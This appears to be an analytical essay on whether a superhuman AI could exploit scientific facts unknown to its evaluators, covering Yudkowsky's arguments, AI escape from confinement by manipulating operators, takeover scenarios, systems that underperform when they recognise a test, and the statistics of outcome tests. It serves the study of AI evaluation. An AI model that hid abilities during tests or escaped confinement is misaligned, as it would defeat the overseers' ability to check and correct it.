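# Could a superhuman AI act through scientific facts its evaluators do not know?

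## The claim and its three kinds of unknown fact

In AI safety, strong cognitive uncontainability means that an agent knows facts its observers don't and can use them in plans the observers would not recognise as workable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined the term in 2015. The idea matters for testing AI systems because a test can include only the dangers its designers think of, and a system far better at science than any human might act through a fact of physics, biology or engineering that none of them knows.

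The usual illustration is an air conditioner. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagines eleventh-century people who want to cool a house. They could understand a proposal to run cold river water over surfaces near the rooms. But they would not recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution unless someone explained the machine or ran it in front of them.

An air conditioner moves heat using a fluid that boils at a low temperature. A compressor squeezes the vapour, which makes it hot. The vapour flows through a coil outside the house, gives up heat to the outdoor air and turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into an indoor coil, where the pressure is much lower. At that pressure it boils well below room temperature, absorbing heat from the air in the room.

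A medieval engineer with a correct drawing of an air conditioner could name most of the parts, such as the pipes, pump, valve and closed loop. He could even do without electricity, since a water wheel, which he knew about, could in principle turn the compressor. But he would have no reason to expect cold air, because the design relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that he does not know. This relation is a regularity, meaning a dependable pattern in how the world behaves. Regularities range from basic laws of physics to the quirks of one type of device.

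### Unpredictable moves and unrecognisable plans

Yudkowsky separates this situation from a more ordinary one, which he calls Vingean unpredictability, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it did by making the predicted moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict exactly where a stronger player will move.

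The weaker player still knows the rules, can tell when he has lost, and knows that the program will not reach out and knock over the board. Yudkowsky calls the program uncontainable for a novice on the chessboard but easy to contain in the wider world. How far an agent surpasses its observers depends on the domain. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who has learned the basic strategy, because the game is small enough for people to play perfectly.

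Under strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent wins with an option that its observers did not imagine, could not have invented, and would not understand if they saw it beforehand. Careful inspection can resolve ordinary unpredictability, where the agent only searches familiar options better, but it helps little with the strong kind. The chess novice can work through every reply to the winning line, given enough time, and confirm that it wins, because the rules contain everything he needs. The medieval engineer could study his drawing for the rest of his life without learning that the air would come out cold. He would have to build the machine and run it, or learn the missing regularity from someone else.

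The 2015 text makes two qualifications. First, an agent can surprise people without being smarter than they are if it searches a set of possibilities that people handle badly. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing odd things fit this description. Second, a small domain stays small only while the agent acts within it. Every game runs on a physical computer, and Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses player that switches its transistors to form a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

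### How Yudkowsky restated the claim

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's) to kill everyone. The claim about unknown facts appears in four of its points.

Point 28 generalizes the chess argument. The AI is better than people in the domain where they use it, so they cannot go through all the possibilities it examines, and it considers options that they do not. Point 29 is that an output has its real effect after passing through a very large environment that people only partly understand, and that they cannot tell from reading the output whether the effect will be good.

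Point 30 concerns what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, an action strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Any such act that people cannot already carry out would depend on something the AI has worked out and they have not. At the least, the AI would know that certain steps lead to a certain result, and people could not rely on their own knowledge to find everything else those steps would do. He concludes that humans cannot fully check in advance any output powerful enough for a pivotal act. This is the most contestable of the four points, since checking a plan often takes less knowledge than finding it, as the chess novice with the winning line shows. It holds only where the plan's success depends on facts the checker does not know.

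In point 36, Yudkowsky gives examples of such facts and returns to the air conditioner, now as people in the thirteenth century would see it. He uses the word "magic" for a strategy that people would not understand even after seeing it. His main example in 2022 comes from the human mind rather than physics. People understand their own brains poorly, and brains show strange effects such as optical illusions and afterimages. An AI on an isolated computer that can only talk to its operators might escape by manipulating them. He infers that confinement can work only on fairly weak systems.

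Yudkowsky returned to the idea in 2025 with his colleague Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Quirk's review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the book's central guess that a superintelligence would come with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the encounter to the Aztecs facing guns, and they also imagine an ancient blacksmith who learns to build a refrigerator. The blacksmith is the closer parallel to the medieval engineer, and his example adds that a person can carry out every step of a plan without knowing what the finished thing will do. The Aztec comparison is looser because one shot was enough to show what a gun did, if not how, and because the Spanish victory also owed a great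 deal to smallpox and local allies.

The book distinguishes "hard calls" from "easy calls". Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which technology a superintelligence would use, which is a hard call. They consider it an easy call that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, much as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without foreseeing any of its moves. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but doubts another step in the book, where an AI grows smarter and invents new options for itself. Quirk thinks this step takes a leap of creativity that the book does not prove an AI would make. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) also treats the book's larger thesis as unproven.

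The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a more modest claim about foresight. Its page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* says that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the next century's inventions but would not have been helpless. Scientists have described some inventions decades or centuries before anyone could build them, where the physics allowed them to reason ahead. The page then discusses molecule-sized machines, Yudkowsky's usual example of how an AI might overpower humanity. Another page, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, says that if people asked an AI for an invention, confirming that it does what its maker claims and nothing else would be about as hard as understanding a machine from an advanced alien race that had a strong reason to trick its customers.

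### What evaluators do, and why they might get one attempt

An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system before or during its use. Some evaluators work for the company that built the system, others for outside organisations or government institutes. A typical evaluation starts from a harm already described, such as breaking into a computer network. The evaluator writes tasks that a system would have to complete to cause that harm, gives the system suitable tools, runs it many times and scores the results. The developer then compares the scores with a limit and decides whether to release the system, add safeguards or hold it back. Evaluators may also read the system's plans for signs of danger, or run it on a computer without a network connection.

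All of this depends on someone having described the harm. If an unknown regularity let a system affect the world by a route nobody had considered, no task would measure its ability to use that route. A person reading the plan would be like the medieval engineer with his drawing.

In most engineering, this kind of ignorance is tolerable because people learn from failures such as a burst boiler and improve the next design. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would not work with a superintelligence. In a passage that Quirk quotes, they describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. People can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it "on the first try". Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers cannot test in exactly the environment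 where it has to work and cannot retrieve after launch.

The comparison covers only failures that nobody survives. A system that used an unknown regularity to do something strange but limited, such as sending a signal out of an isolated computer, would reveal that regularity to its evaluators. Yudkowsky grants in his 2022 list that people can learn a great deal from systems too weak to kill them, but he worries that some dangers appear only in stronger ones. How reassuring testing is therefore depends partly on whether moderately capable systems would stumble on unknown regularities first, and do so where their testers could see it.

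### Unknown laws, unknown consequences and unknown device properties

Talk of facts that nobody knows can mean very different things, and the evidence for and against them differs just as much.

An unknown law is a basic particle, force or rule of physics that nobody has discovered. For example, glassmakers coloured household bowls and vases with uranium from about the 1830s, but nobody knew that uranium gives off penetrating radiation until Henri Becquerel noticed its effect on photographic plates in 1896. The forces inside the atomic nucleus that cause this radiation were still unknown then.

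An unknown consequence is an effect that follows from known laws but that nobody has derived or observed. The formation of Teflon, the coating on non-stick pans, was once an example. By 1930 physicists had the quantum mechanics that governs chemical bonds, and in principle the properties of every plastic followed from it. But no one had worked out that the molecules of one particular gas would link up into a slippery solid that resists heat. Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, found the solid in 1938 when he cut open a cylinder of the gas that seemed to be empty.

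An unknown device property is a behaviour of a particular device that its designers left out of their description of it. For example, an old pocket calculator can make a nearby AM radio buzz, and the buzz changes as the calculator works. The calculator's circuit diagram shows keys, logic and a display, but no transmitter. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that changing currents emit radio waves, so the gap is in the description of the calculator rather than in the science. Such gaps can have much more serious effects. In Rowhammer, a well-known fault in memory chips, repeatedly accessing one row of cells changes bits in nearby rows.

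The argument needs only one of the three kinds of unknown fact. Proof that no unknown law could make a difference in a data centre or a laboratory would still leave open what known laws allow a protein, a new material or a memory chip to do.

The air conditioner example fits this scheme a little awkwardly. The medieval engineer knew neither the basic laws of motion and heat nor their consequences, so the distinction between the two hardly existed for him. A modern physicist would class the cooling cycle as a consequence, since the fluid's behaviour follows from the motion of its molecules and the forces between them. The example therefore supports the idea of undiscovered forces less than it may seem to. It shows how much a designer can do with ordinary matter that an intelligent observer does not expect. Yudkowsky's appeal to the human mind also concerns unknown consequences, since brains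 consist of ordinary matter and people lack an account of how brains respond to unusual inputs.

### Two replies

The first reply is that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, as Sean Carroll argues, and that a superintelligence would have to obey them. The second is that new science needs experiments, which are slow and which people can observe.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, gives a careful version of the reply from known physics. It argues that a superintelligence might refine physics but is very unlikely to overturn established laws. Even a very clever chemist cannot turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The reply is strongest against unknown laws and weaker against unknown consequences and unknown device properties, which are compatible with all known laws.

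The reply that experiments are slow applies to more cases, because a designer who cannot calculate how a new material or an undocumented chip will behave has to test it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat both replies as standard objections, and *Resources for Chapter 6*, from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, lists them among the questions the book answers. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they concede that even very fast and able thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. But they expect the wait to hold a superintelligence back much less than people suppose, because better reasoning can draw more from each experiment and from existing data.

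## The argument premise by premise, and what a test can catch

The reply from known physics and the reply from slow experiments attack different steps of the argument about unknown facts. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Some facts that nobody knows would be useful to an agent trying to affect the world.
2. An AI system can learn such a fact from evidence it can get.
3. The system can learn the fact before its evaluators do.
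4. Acting on the fact can cause harm that nobody can undo.
5. Tests cover only what evaluators can conceive.

If all five premises hold, a system could pass every test and then cause irreversible harm in a way nobody had tested. Known physics is relevant to premise 1, and slow experiments are relevant to premises 2 and 3.

The first four premises are empirical, since they depend on what the world contains, how well the system learns and how fast people learn alongside it. The fifth is true of one kind of test and false of another, though it looks conceptual because people seemingly cannot write a test for something they cannot conceive.

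Each premise is easy to grant on its own, but a single fact has to satisfy all of the first four. Premise 1 is almost certainly true of something, since chemists will find useful compounds next year that nobody knows today. But the system must also be able to learn the fact from available evidence, the people watching must still not know it, and it must be powerful enough to do lasting damage. These requirements are hard to meet together, because people may also find a fact that is easy to learn from existing data. The argument also concludes only that harm could happen. If each of the first four premises has a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 6%.

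No premise concerns what the system wants. A system with harmless aims could still set off an effect that it only partly understood.

### Rich domains and the record of surprises

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes about the limits of AI safety. His paper *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) collects the usual arguments for and against strong cognitive uncontainability. The arguments in favour start from the complexity of the world and from history.

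*Rich domain*, a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, calls a domain rich when people cannot search through all its best strategies and its known mechanics do not let them rule out an outcome absolutely. Chess meets only the first condition. Nobody can search every game, but anyone who knows the rules can be certain that a bishop will never legally reach a square of the other colour. Human psychology meets both, as far as anyone can tell.

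A real game of chess can also be won in ways that have nothing to do with good moves. The companion entry *real is rich* lists some of them, including bribing the referees, drugging the opponent and switching pieces while he looks away. Nearly everything on the list relies on facts that everyone knows, so the list is better evidence that people fail to imagine some plans than that they lack facts.

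Complexity can also limit the agent. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that some domains limit what any intelligence can do, and gives predicting the human brain as an example. If tiny differences in a brain's starting state grow quickly, nobody can measure that state precisely enough to predict the brain far ahead. This weakens the argument from richness but doesn't defeat it, because influencing people doesn't always require such predictions. An optical illusion works on almost everyone, and its designer doesn't have to predict anyone's brain in detail.

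The argument from history is inductive. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen what people in the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain. It would be odd if the present generation were the first to know everything that matters. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists discoveries and inventions from a single century, 1925 to 2025, including quantum theory, the structure of DNA, penicillin treatment, jet aircraft and the atomic bomb.

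These were different kinds of surprise. The atomic bomb depended on nuclear fission, which nobody had observed in 1925. Moulds had always made penicillin, and its effect on bacteria was an unknown consequence of ordinary chemistry. Jet aircraft needed better metals and compressors more than new facts. Most practical surprises since the 1940s have come from applying laws that physicists already knew. The induction is therefore good evidence that useful consequences of known laws remain undiscovered, but rather weaker evidence that useful new laws do.

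The past century of discoveries gives little support to premise 3. Those discoveries came from millions of people with laboratories, who published most of what they found, whereas the argument about AI requires a system that makes discoveries before anyone else does.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) tells the story of Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War who had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. Leahy insisted, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, uses the story to show how absurd a real possibility can look to an informed person. Leahy could have asked the physicists building the bomb why they disagreed with him, but an evaluator would have no such experts to ask if only an AI system knew the relevant fact.

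### Lead, gold and the empty sky

However, people understand some domains well enough to set firm limits on what is possible. The standard example is that a chemist cannot turn lead into gold. A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus, and a gold atom has 79. Chemical reagents rearrange the electrons around the nucleus, with energies roughly a million times too small to remove protons.

The limit applies to a method, though, not to the result. Particle accelerators have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold by knocking protons out of the nuclei. To be sure that a system could not make gold, evaluators would have to rule out every method, including any they had never heard of. They could be much more confident if they knew that the system had only chemical reagents to work with.

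A second argument for limits comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that there has been time for many civilisations to spread through our galaxy, yet we see no sign of any. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applies it to faster-than-light travel. If some undiscovered law allowed such travel, other civilisations could have reached Earth from much farther away, and their absence would be harder to explain. The same reasoning counts against any undiscovered physics that would let many civilisations do something visible from Earth. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about time travel into the past, since the present is not full of visitors from the future.

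This is weak evidence because it depends on other civilisations existing. If there are none, we can't learn anything about physics from the empty sky. It also covers only effects visible across interstellar distances. An astronomer on another planet couldn't see a trick that changed a bit in a memory chip, or even one that killed everybody in a city. The Fermi argument is therefore most useful for ruling out physics with spectacular effects, and almost useless for ruling out the small effects that matter for confining a computer.

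People sometimes argue, along the same lines, that if a simple disaster were possible on Earth, it would have happened by accident already. Nielsen replies that the absence of an accident is poor evidence about what a deliberate search would find. His example is ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes all the water it touches. He does not think ice-nine is likely. But water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion have tried only a tiny fraction of them, and someone who understood water deeply could search for the dangerous arrangements directly. If other civilisations exist, the Fermi argument is stronger on this point, because they would also search deliberately.

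### Selecting good surprises

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is mainly about how quickly a self-improving AI could grow in ability, and one short part discusses what he calls returns on unknown unknowns. New discoveries can rule out inventions. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, did not know that nothing can travel faster than light. But Yudkowsky argues that a rational agent will look for the helpful surprises and ignore the rest, so uncertainty about what is possible should raise people's estimate of what a smarter agent can do.

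Suppose an agent has ten unfamiliar options, each independently and equally likely to gain or lose 100 dollars. If it cannot tell them apart, it picks at random and gains nothing on average. But if it can tell which options make money, it has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of gaining 100 dollars, because it needs only one good option among the ten.

So the selection argument depends on premise 2. To select helpful unknown facts, an agent must first learn them, or at least have some evidence about whether they would help. The argument also assumes that some unfamiliar options would serve the agent better than the familiar ones. If both assumptions hold, the argument succeeds and explains why people should not assume that good and bad surprises cancel out.

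Yudkowsky worries that his own argument seems impossible to defeat, because someone can always appeal to one more thing that nobody has thought of. An argument that no evidence could defeat would reach the same conclusion whatever the world was like. He admits that if there were no large unknown returns, he does not know how people could discover that. He says his case does not need the argument, and he denies that a being slightly smarter than people would be certain to take over the universe in five seconds. He thinks the argument matters most for policies that work only if someone has correctly bounded what a smarter agent can do. Releasing a powerful system because it passed its tests is one such policy.

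The worry is less serious once the argument is written as numbered premises. Physicists can measure how completely the known laws account for everyday matter, engineers can count how often devices turn out to have undocumented behaviour, and researchers can record how much data AI systems need to make discoveries. Such evidence could make the argument much more or much less likely to be right, even if it never settled the matter.

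### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy offers a proof of a different claim, that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. The proof extends the argument about Deep Blue from chess moves to every kind of decision. Anyone who could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions would be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence.

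The step from predicting a system's decisions to being as smart as the system is weak. A poor chess player can predict a chess program's moves by running a second copy of it, provided the program contains no randomness. An evaluator does something similar by running a copy of an AI system in a test. If running a copy does not count as prediction, the proof shows only that an unaided person cannot outthink a superintelligence at every step, which is already close to the definition of superintelligence.

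The proof also does not involve unknown facts. It applies equally to a chess program whose designers know every legal move. It supports the claim that evaluators cannot list all of a system's plans in advance, but gives no reason to think those plans would rely on undiscovered science.

Yampolskiy grants that people can often predict where a system will end up without predicting each step. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and Nielsen, who suggests using the laws of physics to exclude some futures. This concession matters more for testing than the proof does, because an evaluator can often measure a result without following the steps that led to it.

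### Harm that nobody can undo

At least one grim example supports Premise 4. Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected an explosion equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that one, lithium-7, would play no part. Instead it turned into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that feeds the explosion, much faster than they expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused deaths, though people dispute how many.

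In 1946 the physicists investigated a worse possibility, that a thermonuclear explosion could set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not.

Castle Bravo shows that an unknown consequence can do irreversible harm even when nobody intends it. But the unexpected reaction made an enormous bomb two and a half times as powerful, and could have done no harm without the bomb. For the argument about AI to hold, there must be an unknown fact that could turn much more modest means into a disaster.

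Nielsen's 2023 notes describe an imaginary planet where such a fact exists. The planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out, and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. But with a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, the magnesium would burn hot enough to take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire would spread across the sand. The inhabitants would not suspect the danger until they understood a good deal of chemistry, and then they could easily start the fire.

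The example shows that premise 4 is compatible with known physics, but not that Earth has a similar weakness. In 2023 Nielsen left open whether humanity will discover cheap, simple technologies that could destroy it. By 2026 he thought it very likely that a superintelligence would find such technologies, though he noted that people's intuitions about this vary greatly with their expertise.

### Tests of a mechanism and tests of an outcome

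Writers on AI testing have accepted something like premise 5 for years. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists "unknown threat models" among the limits of testing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model trained partly on genetic data, which might notice a biological danger that people miss. Evaluators can sometimes bring out a hidden skill by training the system on examples of it, but they have no examples of a type of flaw that nobody has discovered.

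Premise 5 is true more or less by definition for a mechanism test, which names the route to a harm and checks whether the system can use it. Before anyone knew about Rowhammer, for instance, nobody could have written a test of whether a system can change bits by repeatedly accessing a neighbouring memory row.

An outcome test measures a result, whatever caused it. An evaluator could fill a computer's memory with a known pattern, let the system run a program that has no permission to change that memory, and then compare every bit with the original. Memory makers check their chips in roughly this way. A changed bit would show that something had altered the memory, even if nobody could explain how. Similarly, a meter on the power cable could show that a computer was using more energy than its work accounted for.

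A message is harder to measure, because a receiver has to listen on the right channel. An evaluator could get around this by running one copy of the system on an isolated computer that contains a random 20-digit number and having a second copy outside try to report the number. A correct report would be overwhelming evidence of a channel between them, since the chance of guessing the number is one in a hundred billion billion. The evaluator would not need to know whether the channel was radio, heat or something that no physicist had described.

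Becquerel's photographic plates worked like this too, since they registered radiation that he could not explain.

An outcome test can therefore catch an unknown mechanism, but only if the system acts on the fact during the test and the evaluator measures the outcome this changes. The second condition is easier to meet than it may seem, because people can list the results they fear, such as deaths, stolen data and loss of control over a machine, much more completely than the ways those results could happen. An evaluator can also check the instruments by deliberately flipping a bit in memory and seeing whether they detect it. But the evaluator will still miss effects the instruments don't measure, such as a radio signal when they check only memory, and damage that appears after the test ends.

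Making sure that the system acts is harder. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a set of known software flaws. With better supporting tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The model had the ability in both cases, but the first test did not bring it out. A system might also perform badly on purpose because it recognises a test. For known skills, evaluators can check their methods on a system that they know has the skill, but nobody can build such a reference system for an unknown fact.

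Some outcomes are also too dangerous to wait for and observe. The instruments at the Castle Bravo nuclear test could measure the size of the explosion only after it had happened.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose an evaluator has good instruments and runs a system 3,000 times without a failure. The *rule of three* turns this into a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

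(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 trials this gives 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A system that fails on average once in every thousand trials would complete 3,000 without a failure just under 5% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests and gives 2,995 as the number of trials needed at this rate. The number is 299 for a rate of 1% and 29,956 for a rate of 0.01%.

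A bound of 0.1% is informative about common failures but not very reassuring about catastrophic ones. A service handling a million requests a day could fail on a thousand of them and still be within the bound. An evaluator would need about 3 million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 120 tasks, each in 25 slightly different versions, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction that Kaur describes divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, which is 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 880 independent trials and raises the bound to roughly 0.34%. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate. When an expert tries a hundred approaches in a row, adapting each to the last result, the whole campaign counts as a single trial.

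### When the bound lapses

The calculation gives an upper limit on the system's failure rate in the test. To apply the limit to the system after release, the evaluator has to assume that the rate stays the same.

That assumption fails if the system learns something new. Suppose the system does not know about some unknown device property during the test. Its rate of failures through that property is zero, so the evaluator should expect 3,000 clean trials. A week after release, the system works out the property from records of hardware errors, and may then be able to use it every time it tries. The test result is still true of the system as it was, but it does not limit what the system can do now. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a system can learn new skills on its own, evaluators no longer have a fixed set of abilities to measure.

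The bound also does not hold if the system knows the fact from the start but acts on it only outside tests. Such a system would pass all 3,000 trials, as would a system that did not know the fact, so the result cannot help the evaluator tell them apart.

Even a system that never changes can meet new situations. Suppose it fails only in a situation that appears once in 100,000 test tasks but in most tasks after release. A test of 3,000 tasks then has a 97% chance of missing that situation. Kaur makes the general point that, without some assumption connecting test conditions to real use, a test that finds no harm puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use.

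Better statistics can relax some of these requirements. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a system's next output will contain a type of failure nobody has seen before. The method builds on an old problem about counting species. If a naturalist has seen 1,000 animals, and 20 of them are the only members of their species seen so far, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The paper extends this idea so that developers can check the estimate as often as they like and stop testing when it is low enough.

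In a trial on records of AI coding agents, in which 538 types of failure had been identified, the method needed about 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. Nobody has to list the types of failure beforehand, so the method deals with one sort of unknown. But it needs a reliable way to recognise a failure, which makes it a kind of outcome test. It also needs the test tasks to match those the system will meet later, or to differ from them in a known way.

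In this setting, the chance of a new type of failure can only fall as testers see more types. Li and colleagues explain that the problem would be "hopeless" if the failure rate could change arbitrarily between trials, because past trials would provide no information about future ones. A system that discovers a usable fact after its last test could produce that kind of change. Evaluators could repeat the tests whenever the system has learned something substantial, or keep measuring outcomes after release. Continued measurement can catch the first use of an unknown fact but not prevent it, so its value depends on whether people could recover.

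## Theory and precision measurement: is the physics of everyday energies complete?

An AI system could act through an unknown law only if that law affected things within its reach, such as computers, chemicals, laboratory equipment and people. Sean Carroll, a physicist and philosopher, argues that no such law exists. He made the claim in blog posts in 2010 and gave the full argument in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021, published as a book chapter in 2022). "Supervenes" here means that nothing about a table or a cat could differ unless the particles and fields that make it up also differed.

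The Core Theory combines the Standard Model, which covers every known particle and every known force except gravity, with general relativity for weak gravity. Gravity is weak in this sense almost everywhere outside black holes, the very early universe and perhaps neutron stars. Physicists lack a full quantum theory of gravity, but *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) points out that they have one that works at ordinary energies. That is enough to include gravity in the Core Theory.

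### The argument in six steps

Carroll's everyday range covers the energies, densities and temperatures that people meet in normal life, including sunlight. His argument runs as follows:

1. The laws that underlie everyday life very probably take the form of an effective field theory.
2. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, and it agrees with every experiment in the everyday range.
3. A theory of this type could be wrong in only two ways. The known fields could behave differently from what physicists think, or there could be additional fields.
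4. If the known fields behaved differently enough to matter, they would grossly violate what physicists expect of effective field theories, and experiments also limit how differently they can behave.
5. Experiments show that any additional fields are too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.
6. So there is good reason to believe that people know the laws underlying everyday life completely.

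### How an effective field theory works

A field has a value at every point in space, like the magnetic field around a fridge magnet. In quantum field theory, particles are ripples in fields. An electron is a ripple in the electron field, and a particle of light is a ripple in the electromagnetic field. Ripples with more energy have shorter wavelengths, and a wave hardly responds to details much smaller than its wavelength. For example, a long ocean swell passes a thin pole almost unchanged. Low-energy particles have long wavelengths, so they hardly respond to what happens at very short distances.

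In the 1970s the physicist Kenneth Wilson turned this idea into a systematic method. A physicist chooses a cutoff energy, written Λ, and combines the effects of everything above it into the constants of a simpler theory for everything below it. The heavy particles no longer appear in the equations and affect only how strongly the light particles interact. The result is an effective field theory, which is accurate below a stated energy whatever happens above it.

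Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of radioactive beta decay is an early example. Fermi treated the decay as four particles meeting at a single point. A heavy particle, the W boson, actually passes between them, but at low energies it travels too short a distance to make a difference. Physicists measure the theory's one constant from decay rates. They can then calculate that the theory must fail before energies reach several hundred billion electronvolts, because there it gives probabilities above 100%. In 1983 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the W boson, with a mass equivalent to about 80 billion electronvolts. Fermi's theory still works well for radioactive decay.

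Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, makes the force between two masses proportional to 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them, and nothing in the formula shows where it stops being accurate. We now know that it fails when gravity is strong, and Mercury's orbit shows a slight effect of this. But as Carroll notes, nobody could have known beforehand where it would fail. It might have failed for very weak gravity, for fast objects or for antimatter.

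To see why an effective field theory is different, take the simplest case, a single field φ. Carroll writes its potential energy as a series:

*V* = ½*m*²φ² + *c*₃Λφ³ + *c*₄φ⁴ + (*c*₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (*c*₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here *m* is the particle's mass, and each *c* is a dimensionless number that physicists expect to be roughly 1. The terms with Λ in the denominator can represent the effects of unknown high-energy physics. In a process with energy *E*, a term with 1/Λ has a relative effect of about *E*/Λ, and a term with 1/Λ² about (*E*/Λ)². If Λ is 10¹¹ electronvolts and a chemical reaction involves 10 electronvolts, these effects are about one part in 10¹⁰ and one part in 10²⁰. The effects grow with energy, so high-energy experiments should reveal them long before chemistry experiments could.

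An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses one volt. Carroll's figures show how far everyday processes lie below the energies that physicists have tested:

| Process or limit | Energy per particle (electronvolts) |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | about 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Holding the electron in a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Fusion of two heavy forms of hydrogen | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
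| Carroll's upper limit for everyday life | 10⁹ |
| Energy up to which physicists have thoroughly tested the Core Theory | about 10¹¹ |

The energy of each particle matters here, not the energy of the whole object. A moving train has a lot of energy, but each of its atoms has very little. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest machine, collides protons at about 10¹³ electronvolts. Carroll uses the lower figure of 10¹¹ because each proton's energy is shared among many smaller particles.

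The margin of safety depends on the process. The energies of chemistry and electronics are about ten billion times below the tested limit, but Carroll's own upper limit for everyday life, 10⁹ electronvolts, is only a hundred times below it. At that energy, a term proportional to 1/Λ could change results by 1%, so physicists must rely more on direct tests, which accelerators have provided for decades. An AI system with a data centre and a chemistry laboratory would work at energies near the bottom of the table.

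Frank Wilczek, the physicist who named the Core Theory, comes to a similar conclusion in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015). He says physicists have tested the theory's equations much more accurately, and in more extreme conditions, than chemistry, biology or engineering requires. He expects future physicists to add to the theory but not discard its core.

### Particles nobody has seen

Suppose an unknown particle, X, affected ordinary matter by pushing on electrons. Another particle, Y, would have to carry the push. Physicists draw this as a diagram in which time runs from left to right. An electron and an X come in, exchange a Y and go out.

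Crossing symmetry is a property of quantum field theory that lets physicists turn this diagram on its side. Any particle that then runs backwards in time counts as its antiparticle, so the turned diagram shows an electron and an anti-electron annihilating into a Y, which becomes an X and an anti-X. The same mathematical expression, with the energies and directions exchanged, gives the probability of both processes. So if X acts noticeably on electrons, physicists can make it by colliding electrons with anti-electrons at high enough energy.

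The X would pass through the detector without leaving tracks, because a particle that left them would already be known. But physicists could still detect it indirectly, through its effect on the Z boson, a heavy particle related to the W. The Z can decay in many ways, and each additional way makes it decay sooner. Faster decay spreads the Z's energy over a wider range, which physicists can measure. The Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), which ran at CERN from 1989 to 2000, made millions of Z bosons for this measurement.

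Neutrinos, which hardly interact with anything, also escape unseen. Physicists therefore express the rate of invisible decays as a number of neutrino types. The Standard Model has three, and Carroll quotes the LEP result as 2.9840 ± 0.0082. One more type would have given a result close to 4. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts (half the mass of the Z) interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do.

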